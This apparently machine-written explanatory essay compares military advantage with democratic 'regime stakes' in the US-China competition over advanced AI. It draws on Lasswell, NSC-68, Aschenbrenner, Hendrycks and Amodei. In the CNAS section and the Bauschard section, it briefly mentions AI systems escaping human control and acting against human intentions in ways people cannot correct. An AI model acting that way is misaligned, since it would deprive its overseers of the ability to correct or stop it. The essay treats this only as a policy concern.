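# Political Regime Stakes versus Military Advantage in the Competition over Advanced AI

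## What is being compared and where the question comes from

The United States and China are competing to build and use advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and analysts disagree about what is chiefly at stake. Some say it is military advantage, meaning a state's greater ability to defeat, coerce or deter rivals by force. Others say it is "regime stakes", meaning what advanced AI could change about democratic government and individual freedom, at home or abroad. A few reject both answers. Hardly anyone in the debate cares about only one of the two. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy statement from the company that makes the Claude models, raises both in one sentence, warning that governments will soon be able to use AI to "repress citizens at unprecedented scale" and that AI may even shift the balance of power between countries. The disagreement is about which matters more, and it began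 before AI.

### The terms

A political regime is the set of rules that determine who governs a country, how power passes from one set of rulers to the next, and what rulers may do to citizens. Cancelling an election changes the regime, while electing a new president does not. In a liberal democracy, voters choose the government freely, and law, courts and individual rights limit what it may do. In an autocracy, citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections. Totalitarianism is autocracy that tries to control nearly all of public and private life. Regime stakes therefore include several quite different events: an existing autocracy could become harder to overthrow, a foreign autocracy could come to dominate a free country, or the elected leaders of a free country could use AI to escape the voters and courts that restrain them.

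Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. An intelligence explosion is one possible route from AGI to superintelligence, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, and capability rises fast. This matters to the rivalry because a small head start could grow. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that rapidly self-improving AI could widen the gap between the leading AI powers and everyone else. A country would have a decisive strategic advantage if its lead grew large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, use a related term, "decisive economic advantage", for an early lead in AGI that compounds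 until others can no longer close it.

IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that President Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and that he has said all US documents will use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. In official US documents from late 2026, "super intelligence" can therefore also mean AI of any kind.

### The rivalry in late 2026

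Segal calls the AI world bipolar. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in clusters of the chips that train and run AI models, and China had about 15 percent. Those figures are now old, and the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that Chinese advances had left American policy at a crossroads. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's own priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress as well.

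The American and Chinese governments compete and negotiate at the same time. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips, and in November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology (*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, 2026). Two months earlier, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to open a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

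A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the superpowers and one between around five firms. Segal puts private investment in American AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. If the US government wants military power from AI, it therefore has to get it from firms it does not run, and those firms may refuse some uses. Segal cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

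### Five ways AGI could shift power

The fullest recent map of the subject is CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its authors make no judgment on whether AGI will arrive. They assume a world in which it exists or is imminent, and ask how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose geopolitical power as a result. They propose five mechanisms:

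- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them
- downstream political effects

Military capability is thus one of five mechanisms, though the first feeds it, since a richer country can afford a larger arsenal. Politics comes last and is labeled "downstream". The same report's recommendations give some idea of what the political mechanism involves: programs to cushion AGI's effects on society to preserve social cohesion, limits on the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure, and AGI products for other countries that are compatible with democracy.

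The framework measures only geopolitical power. If the Chinese government used AGI to make dissent impossible inside China, but its standing against the United States stayed the same, that would count as no change under the framework. CNAS set out to study the balance of power, so this is not a fault in the report, but it means the list can't be used to rank the two concerns. A reader who cares about freedom for its own sake needs a separate measure of it.

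CNAS also warns that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes it might fail. People usually raise this point against military forecasts, but it applies equally to repression, because a secret police force also has to make the technology work at a price it can afford.

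The two concerns differ more clearly in when they apply. The report divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. A decisive strategic advantage is mainly a concern in the third phase. A government can use AI against its own citizens in any phase, whether it leads or trails, so a country could lose the race and still become more repressive.

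### Three questions inside "central concern"

*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, observes that neither the governments nor the companies in the contest have a clear idea of what "winning" would look like. Some of the confusion comes from phrases like "central concern", "the real stakes" and "what matters most", which conflate three questions: which outcome matters more in itself, which AI is more likely to change, and which should guide policy.

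A person can consistently give different answers to the questions of which loss is worse, which loss AI makes more likely, and which loss to spend money preventing. Suppose a legislator scores the loss of free government in her country as a harm of 10, and the loss of its military edge, with the danger to lives and territory that follows, as a harm of 4. She thinks AI raises the chance of losing the military edge by ten percentage points and the chance of losing free government by only two. She therefore puts the regime first on the first question and the military first on the second, and the added expected harm is also greater for the military, at 0.4 against 0.2. But if a fixed budget could reduce either risk by one percentage point, spending it on arms would prevent 0.04 of expected harm, while spending it on courts and elections would prevent 0.1, so her policy would put the regime first.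 If the same money could reduce the military risk by five points instead, her policy would put the military first, even though her values and forecast had not changed.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation wrongly treats the two losses as unrelated, as an advocate of military strength would point out. If losing the military edge might itself end free government, the harm assigned to losing the edge should include that risk. In the case where the money removes one point of either risk, the legislator should then switch to arms only if she thinks losing the edge has more than a 60 percent chance of ending free government. At 60 percent, the added harm is 6, which raises the harm of losing the edge from 4 to 10, the same as the harm of losing free government.

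Much of the apparent clash of values is therefore a disagreement about cause and effect. Most people value a military edge for what it protects, and free government is usually among the most important of those things. But it is just as possible that the effort to stay ahead militarily would damage free government. Americans argued about both effects in the mid-twentieth century.

### The garrison state and NSC-68

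The American political scientist Harold Lasswell made the classic statement of the second link. In *The Garrison State* (1941), he considered the possibility that the great powers were moving toward a world in which soldiers, the "specialists on violence", would replace businessmen as the most powerful group in society.

Lasswell argued that because bombers put civilians in as much danger as troops, a country that expects war has to organise everyone, and its managers come to judge every social change by what it adds to fighting power. He expected plebiscites, which permit only unanimous displays of feeling, to replace elections. Rival parties would disappear, and legislatures would either disappear too or meet briefly each year to ratify the leadership's decisions. Rulers would still speak in the name of the people, and they would depend on war scares to keep the public willing to do without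 consumer goods. Unskilled workers would fare worst, because as machines made their labour less valuable in factories and in battle, the state would have less reason to treat them well.

Lasswell called this a "picture of the probable", not a dogmatic forecast, and said it might be no more likely than other pictures. He did not test it, and he said scholars needed better data on how ruling elites were changing. He contributed a mechanism by which permanent preparation for war can end free government at home, even if the war never comes or the country wins it.

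Nine years later, in January 1950, President Truman ordered a review of national objectives in light of the Soviet Union's probable atomic bomb and possible hydrogen bomb. Paul Nitze, who headed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, was the main author of the resulting secret strategy paper, *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)* (Nitze, 1950). It said the country's fundamental purpose was "to assure the integrity and vitality of our free society". It treated military power as a means to that end, which would deter attack while Americans used other means to build a world in which such a society could flourish. Nitze thought even victory in war would settle little, since a totalitarian system would soon return unless the idea of freedom had gained ground.

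A longer text of the paper, in the documentary collection *Forging the Strategy of Containment*, applies this order of priority to the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The drafters wrote that the country's material capabilities had already been at Soviet disposal, and that the greater loss was in "the intangible scale of values". They counted the fall of a regime separately from any change in the military balance and gave it more weight.

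NSC-68 is less consistent about means. One passage calls force a last resort for a free society and warns that using it without clear necessity endangers the capacity of free people to recover afterwards. A few paragraphs later, the document concludes that "any measures, covert or overt, violent or non-violent" would leave the integrity of the American system intact, provided they served to frustrate the Kremlin and did not turn the peoples under its rule into enemies. That condition protects foreigners but does not address the danger Lasswell had described, that the measures might change the country using them.

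The paper's practical result was an arms build-up. A modern introduction to Nitze's paper records that the request for the military services rose from under $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to over $60 billion in 1951. The Korean War broke out in between and secured the paper's acceptance, so the paper alone cannot explain the increase. Still, NSC-68 is a clear case of people who thought the political regime mattered most and made military strength their first policy priority. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that writes strategy for technological competition, says that NSC-68 inspired its *Vision for Competitiveness*.

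The United States armed heavily for four decades while keeping its elections, legislature and opposition parties. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) seeks to explain why. He starts from the historical rule that war builds strong states, because rulers need taxes, conscripts and officials to fight. After 1945, this pressure to build a stronger state conflicted with the suspicion of central power on which the United States was founded. Friedberg traces that conflict from roughly 1945 to 1961 in five areas: raising money, raising manpower, arms production, military research, and the industries that support defence. In each area, he finds that the serious alternatives to the policies Washington adopted would have required a more powerful and intrusive state. The separation of powers hindered those alternatives, as did beliefs about limited government, which many senior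 officials sincerely held. Friedberg adds that this restraint probably helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union by limiting the strain on the American economy and keeping the public willing to continue the competition.

He does not conclude that weak government is always safe. He writes that if the most determined opponents of state power had got their way after 1945, the results might have been catastrophic, including for liberty. He admires those who saw that the country had to balance strength abroad against freedom at home.

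Friedberg's account has two rivals. In the more common one, the Cold War did produce a garrison state, or at least a "national security state". Friedberg grants that the government grew a great deal, but answers that it grew far less than many influential people then thought survival required. The other account comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who suggested that nuclear weapons let even a weak government field the world's most formidable military, so Washington never needed to mobilise society as Lasswell feared. Friedberg replies that the Soviet Union had the same weapons but built a very different state. This shows that the technology did not dictate the outcome, but it may still have influenced it, and Friedberg himself says that a thorough comparison of the two countries lies outside his book. If Krasner is even partly right, nuclear weapons helped American freedom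 survive the Cold War, and a different technology might not give the same help.

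## The case for putting military advantage first

Nuclear weapons led to a stalemate between Washington and Moscow, but people who put military advantage first expect advanced AI to let the leading country widen its lead until its rivals must accept its terms or lose a war. If they are right, military advantage takes priority over every other stake, because a country that loses such a contest no longer chooses its own form of government.

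### From faster research to disarmed rivals

The argument starts with AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, judge that rapid progress toward fully automated AI research "has empirical support". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about this summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times a human's pace. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) Even if the copies sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

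A government could then put the same workforce on weapons. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines 100 million AI "geniuses" in a data centre, with ten million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence less as a new weapon than as a way to develop every later weapon faster. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure and a "fog of war machine" that hides its owner's intentions behind elaborate deceptions.

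Those who put military advantage first also expect a lead in AI to grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), which calls their view the "dominance doctrine", explains that once AI does most AI research, the side with better AI also improves its AI faster. The gap can then only widen, so the other side can never catch up with whoever crosses that threshold first, even by a little.

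A large enough gap lets the leader coerce its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can subdue adversaries but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it doesn't have to fear even those. Analysts dispute whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, but subnuclear dominance alone would give a government considerable power to threaten others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, but *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* says that advocates of racing usually prefer milder wording, such as Amodei's "robust military superiority".

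The last step in the argument for putting the military first is that courts and elections protect citizens from their own government but not from a foreign army. Voters in a free country may still be able to remove the people responsible for misusing AI at home, but a country that a rival has disarmed keeps its elections only if the rival allows it. The foreign threat is also harder to control at the source, because American laws can govern how American police use AI but not how the People's Liberation Army uses it.

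All of this assumes that the people running the AI keep control of it. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption separates the dominance doctrine from the view that superintelligence would escape human control and destroy or disempower humanity.

### Who makes the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known early version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He writes that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance over those who don't". He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence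 to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. The Gulf War suits his case better than the war in Afghanistan, where the United States had at least as large a technological lead over the Taliban and did not win.

In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, in its *Memos to the President*, asked the White House for several parallel AGI programs modeled on the Manhattan Project, describing the prize as "dominance for the next century". One program would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general. The group also wanted the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals turn against the United States.

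Officials make a plainer argument. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in January 2026 in which Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". He expected AI to "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". Singh (2026) objects in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that Hegseth mentions the "AI arms race" only in passing, under a heading about system architecture, as if nobody disputed that there is one. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said "Speed defines victory in the AI era," as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. When calls for an AI slowdown grew in September, the Pentagon's top AI officer replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach",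 Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

None of these statements depends on an intelligence explosion. Even if AI only improves targeting, planning and drones, as earlier technologies did, a defence ministry would still want the better version. The official case is therefore easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's, but it is only a reason to want ordinary military superiority, not to expect the power to disarm China.

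Amodei's version matters because he wants to slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he argues that companies in democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. If those projects pulled ahead, he writes, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic had argued in May that a government controlling a new AI capability in targeting or drone swarms could field it in "weeks, not years". It asked readers to imagine that a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together on its own.

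Hendrycks and colleagues accept nearly all of the premises but reject the conclusion that a state should try for a monopoly. If a lead would be decisive, a rival who sees one coming has a strong reason to stop it. Satellites could easily spot a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would act before it was finished. Its spies could first steal information, then tamper with training runs. China could then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and missiles if nothing else worked. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the superpowers are already in it. They also expect a full-speed intelligence explosion to end in loss of control. So they want the United States to compete on AI-enabled weapons and chip factories, keep dangerous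 AI away from terrorists, and deter anyone, itself included, from seeking a monopoly. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon AI official, made a similar argument to a House committee. He said that America would out-compete China militarily, but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived".

Aschenbrenner sees the danger of first strikes too. He proposes a lead so clear that Beijing gives up and accepts a deal. But any lead is visible to the rival for a time before it becomes decisive, and that is when the rival has the most to gain from attacking.

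### What a six-month lead is worth

The argument depends on how far a head start in months turns into a gap in capability. One way to measure the gap is in years of ordinary progress, meaning what researchers would achieve in a year without the AI speed-up. If ordinary research has a speed of 1, then:

gap = head start + (leader's speed − follower's speed) × time elapsed

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and AI raises its speed to 10, while the follower stays at 1. After another six months the gap is 0.5 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or five years. Other speeds give very different results from the same head start:

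| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 years |
| 2 | 1 | 1 year |
| 10 | 4 | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 10 | 6 months |
| 10 | 15 | follower ahead by 2 years |

Factories and testing might limit the speed-up to twofold. Suppose half the time it takes to field a new drone goes into design and half into building production lines and running tests. Even if AI made design instantaneous, the second half would remain, so the whole process would be at most twice as fast. The tenfold figure in *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to AI research, and a five-year lead in AI does not amount to a five-year lead in submarines. Cyber operations are mostly software and should come closest to the full speed-up.

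The follower's speed matters just as much. A follower with weaker AI of its own might reach a speed of 4. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an American automated researcher, then runs its own intelligence explosion with less caution. If China moved at a speed of 15 and the United States at 10, China would erase a six-month head start in about five weeks.

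The gap keeps widening, as the dominance doctrine requires, only if the leader keeps accelerating. Suppose the follower reaches a speed of 10 six months after the leader did, when it gets to where the leader began. If both then run at that speed, the gap stays at five years. If the leader hits a limit, the follower closes the gap within six months. If the leader has reached a speed of 20 by the time the follower reaches 10, the gap doubles to ten years over the following six months.

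In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimates that American models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He thinks the lead could be around 18 months if Chinese developers stopped distilling American models, which means training their own on the American models' outputs. Anthropic competes with those developers, and Singh complains that nobody outside the laboratories can check who is winning. If Chhabra's figures are right, and the leader moves at 10 times ordinary speed until a follower at ordinary speed reaches the leader's starting point, a nine-month lead would grow to seven and a half years of ordinary progress, and an 18-month lead would grow to 15 years.

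A two-year lead would produce the 20-year gap in the Gulf War comparison only if progress ran at 10 times the normal rate, in weapons as well as in AI. Two years is the top of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants the United States to secure. At twice the normal rate, the same lead would produce a gap of only four years. In his June essay, Amodei goes further and suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three years at 10 times the normal rate is 30 years of progress. Even if modern research could get from swords to Marines in a century, doing so in three years would take more than 30 times the normal rate.

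Advocates also want to use the lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner imagines the United States pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe, which he thinks would be possible with a two-year lead but not with a two-month lead. But the pause would shrink the country's military lead by six months, leaving it with no lead if it started only six months ahead.

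### Bauschard's objection

Stefan Bauschard, a debate coach who writes about AI in education, thinks Amodei has left out most of the argument. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough military strength to deter attack. But he objects to the jump from a Chinese lead to Chinese domination, which he calls "an incomplete link chain", a debating term for an argument that skips the steps between a cause and its supposed harm.

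Bauschard asks what China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defences or more AI at work in its factories, and the next model release might reverse their positions. Drones also need minerals, energy, assembly lines, trained engineers and military units that can get them to the fight. He argues that a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese state.

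Others make the same point about use. In the ChinAI newsletter *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding complains that Anthropic assumes AI capabilities will come into wide use almost immediately. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, thinks that once models are "good enough", quick deployment, operational data and links to command systems matter more than model quality.

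The best reply starts from Bauschard's own concession that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. Such attacks don't require minerals or an assembly line. Mythos Preview is evidence that a better model can make a much better attacker, so in this one domain, turning a better model into a military capability takes few further steps.

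The factors that Bauschard lists as neglected may make a Chinese lead look worse where physical weapons are concerned. Amadori and colleagues quote an earlier essay in which Amodei argued that China might take a commanding lead even if the two countries' AI were equal, because it could direct more talent and capital to military uses and has a large industrial base. If turning models into power depends on factories, a Chinese lead in models would be more dangerous than an American lead of the same size. A defender of Amodei can add that an unacceptably large chance of domination is enough reason for a government to act, even without proof.

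This reply justifies fear of a Chinese lead, but it does not establish that the leader would dominate. Amodei's June essay assigns ten million AI workers to drone manufacture without explaining how fast they could get a factory built. Aschenbrenner's answer is robot factories that multiply rapidly, but ordinary factories would have to build the first ones at ordinary speed. Bauschard is right that nobody has shown that weapons would improve at anything like ten times the normal speed. At twice the normal speed, a six-month lead is worth one year, and armies often fight with equipment more than a year older than their enemy's.

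### Strength for its own sake, or for freedom's

Aschenbrenner wants military strength in order to protect liberal democracy. He writes that what is at stake is "whether freedom and democracy can survive for the next century and beyond". In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he also put the survival of liberal democracy ahead of "cool products". He says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its errors. In his position, as in NSC-68, arms are a means of protecting free government.

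Hegseth's memo gives different reasons, taken from a Trump executive order that seeks AI dominance for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". That list does not mention free government, though it could fit under human flourishing or national security. The Special Competitive Studies Project writes of a contest between "free versus authoritarian nations", but most of its memo is about winning. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states try to preserve their relative power in order to survive, because there is no authority above them and they cannot rely on anyone else for protection. That argument applies to Beijing as much as to Washington, regardless of regime.

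If an American president kept the country's AI lead and used it to escape accountability to voters, someone who valued military advantage for itself would still have what they valued most, but for Aschenbrenner the advantage would have failed in its purpose. He admits that anyone who holds such power will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and he offers little more in response than the hope that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". Amodei proposes safeguards. He accepts fully autonomous weapons for defence against foreign adversaries but wants to ban their use at home, and he wants courts and legislatures to oversee them as well as commanders.

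People who value military strength because it protects freedom also have to decide whose freedom they mean. Aschenbrenner would wait until an American victory is certain, then offer China a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous weapons and AI. That bargain might keep the peace and protect existing democracies, but it would also leave the Communist Party in power over 1.4 billion people, with whatever AI tools of repression it had by then.

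## The case that AI-enabled autocracy abroad is the greater danger

Dario Amodei's reasoning implies that Aschenbrenner's bargain could end in disaster even if it satisfied everyone whose main fear is military defeat by China. The people living under the Communist Party might never be able to remove it. Amodei made this argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could be only one or two years away. He is probably more worried about governments and other large organisations using it to seize or keep power than about terrorists using it to kill on a large scale.

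### The people an autocrat needs

An autocrat depends on police, informers, censors and soldiers. Amodei argues that this dependence limits repression, because people often refuse to be inhumane beyond a certain point. A policeman can disobey an order, carry it out badly, or warn the person he has come to arrest. An obedient AI system would do none of these things, so a government that replaced its enforcers with AI would no longer face this limit.

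An autocrat's need for willing enforcers may be the weaker half of the argument, since Stalin and Mao found plenty of people to run their camps and purges. But an autocrat also needs enough enforcers, and Anthropic puts more weight on scale in its May statement. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and says people alone could not have carried out repression on that scale.

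A rough calculation shows how much AI could change this. Suppose one officer can keep up with the conversations of 50 people. Monitoring 1.4 billion people would then take 28 million officers, who would need monitoring themselves. An AI that worked 100 times as fast as an officer could do the same job with 280,000 copies. If it worked only 10 times as fast, it would need 2.8 million, which is still in the range Amodei expects a developer to run on the computers that trained the model. The figure of 50 is a guess, and the government would still need police or machines to make arrests.

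Others had worried about AI and dictatorship before. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *The Atlantic* that twentieth-century dictatorships were handicapped by trying to process all their information in one place, and that AI might turn this into an advantage. He was concerned with how efficient a dictatorship can be rather than with whom it needs, which is Amodei's subject. In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the worry into a policy argument in the *Washington Post*, writing that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian governments would, and would use it to strengthen and extend their power.

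### Four tools

Amodei lists four uses of AI that he thinks favour autocracies, although democracies have legitimate uses for some of them.

One is fully autonomous weapons. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each run by its own AI and all coordinated worldwide by a stronger one. They might defeat any army, and they could also follow every citizen around within the country that controls them.

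Amodei thinks powerful enough AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, then read and make sense of all the messages there. A government could use this surveillance to list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so, and break up pockets of disloyalty before they grew. He has some hope that cyber defence can keep up with attack in general, but not if the attacker has the best AI in the world.

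AI propaganda would rely on agents that had interacted with people for years and could use what they had learned to shape all of those people's opinions. Amodei thinks this could "essentially" brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology. His evidence is thin. The examples he gives, "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends", show that chatbots can strongly influence some users, but they don't show that AI could make most of a population loyal to a government it would otherwise rebel against.

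The last tool is strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century Prussian statesman. It could work out how to combine the other three tools and help with diplomacy, military strategy and economic policy. All four tools fit the argument about enforcers because they would replace soldiers, informers, propagandists and advisers, any of whom might refuse to help.

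### Whom Amodei fears, and what he would allow

Amodei ranks the possible culprits by the severity of the threat they pose, based on their access to AI, political power and record of repression, and puts the Chinese Communist Party first. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be "the default outcome" inside China.

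Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second. Laws such as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of American troops for policing at home, normally keep a democracy from turning its army on its citizens. But a government might get around such laws if it needed only a handful of people to operate its AI. He ranks non-democratic countries that host large data centres third, since they could seize those centres, and AI companies fourth. The companies have the models and the users but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. He admits that including them is awkward for the head of an AI company. He gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how much of China's first place comes from the likelihood of abuse and how much from the harm it would do.

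Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The remedy most relevant to free government is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Amodei rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He considers autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder cases, and would allow them with strong safeguards. He mainly fears that one person or a few could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

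Existing law may not be enough to enforce the rule. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until now the recordings would have been of little use because nobody could sort through them, but AI could transcribe them all and work out what most citizens think of the government. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment. His June essay also proposes that agencies be barred from buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies, and that anyone facing a government action, such as a prosecution, have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case.

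The rule is less clear about foreigners. Amodei wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". An agency might well do that by reading a foreign population's messages and sending it propaganda, practices he calls illegitimate at home. His proposed international taboo on such practices would be hard to defend if democracies used them abroad.

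### Why a balance of power would not be enough

Amodei accepts much of the military case. He considers conquest worse than repression at home because an autocracy that conquered the world could impose totalitarian rule on everyone. He disagrees with the military view about what happens if no country can conquer another.

Amodei reaches this conclusion by answering two objections. The first is that nuclear weapons would deter an attack. He replies that AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. An autocracy might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. The second objection is that countries could defend themselves with their own drones, cyber defences and protection against propaganda. Amodei agrees, but only if they have comparably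 powerful AI, so the objection amounts to hoping for a balance of power.

If that hope comes true, the world could still look like George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which rival superstates fight without end and none can defeat the others. Each government could repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own to resist with. The standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would protect countries from each other, but it would not prevent this repression.

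In an interview after the essay came out, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if the world split in two, one half could be totalitarian "in a way that's very difficult to displace". He also doubted that the split would be peaceful. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows what a war would do to it. If the American and Chinese governments each thought their AI gave them a 90 percent chance of winning, both would be tempted to fight, even though at least one of them would be wrong about its chances.

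Patel's best counterargument was that a government like North Korea's might have much worse AI than everyone else and still have enough to stay in power. So an American lead is inadequate for the same reason that military parity is. Amodei's preferred measure is to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, but he expects this to delay China by a few years at most, which would not prevent repression that might last forever.

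Amodei answers that those years matter because governments will use them to settle the rules for a world with powerful AI, and he wants democracies to have more bargaining power when they do. It is less clear what democracies would do with that power. In the essay, he describes a position stronger than his own, that people could no longer accept autocracy as a form of government. When Patel asked whether this meant the Communist Party could not continue to exist, Amodei said he had been exploring the idea without necessarily endorsing it, though he does believe that authoritarianism will be "a graver thing" after AGI. A commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government would give those governments reasons to do dangerous things first.

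The coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June would be a gentler approach. Members would share chips, trade and defence in return for rejecting AI-powered repression. This gives a government a reason to join only if it values membership more than the ability to repress, which the most repressive governments are the least likely to do. Amodei also suggested to Patel that people in authoritarian countries might one day have personal AI that defends them from surveillance. If their governments couldn't ban it without losing power, it would help the people whom a balance of power leaves out. But he admitted that similar hopes for the internet had failed.

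Patel also asked whether the policy would hurt the people it is meant to help. Since the 1970s, trade with China has made more than a billion people much richer, even though their government stayed authoritarian. In reply, Amodei proposed selling such countries the cures that AI discovers but not the chips or data centres. This would preserve some of the benefits but deny Chinese people much of the growth that comes from having the technology itself.

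How bad a lasting autocratic bloc would be also depends on what one values. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a mostly utilitarian view and argues that some common reasons for disliking the party are less decisive in the long run than they seem. It concedes that the outlook is considerably worse for anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake, as Amodei plainly does. When he called in November for slower AI development and cooperation with China on safety, he still wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026).

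### Drexel's doubts about winning

Amodei and Anthropic assume that whichever country leads in AI will strongly influence how the world uses it. Bill Drexel, now at the Hudson Institute, shares their fear of Chinese techno-authoritarianism but doubts this assumption.

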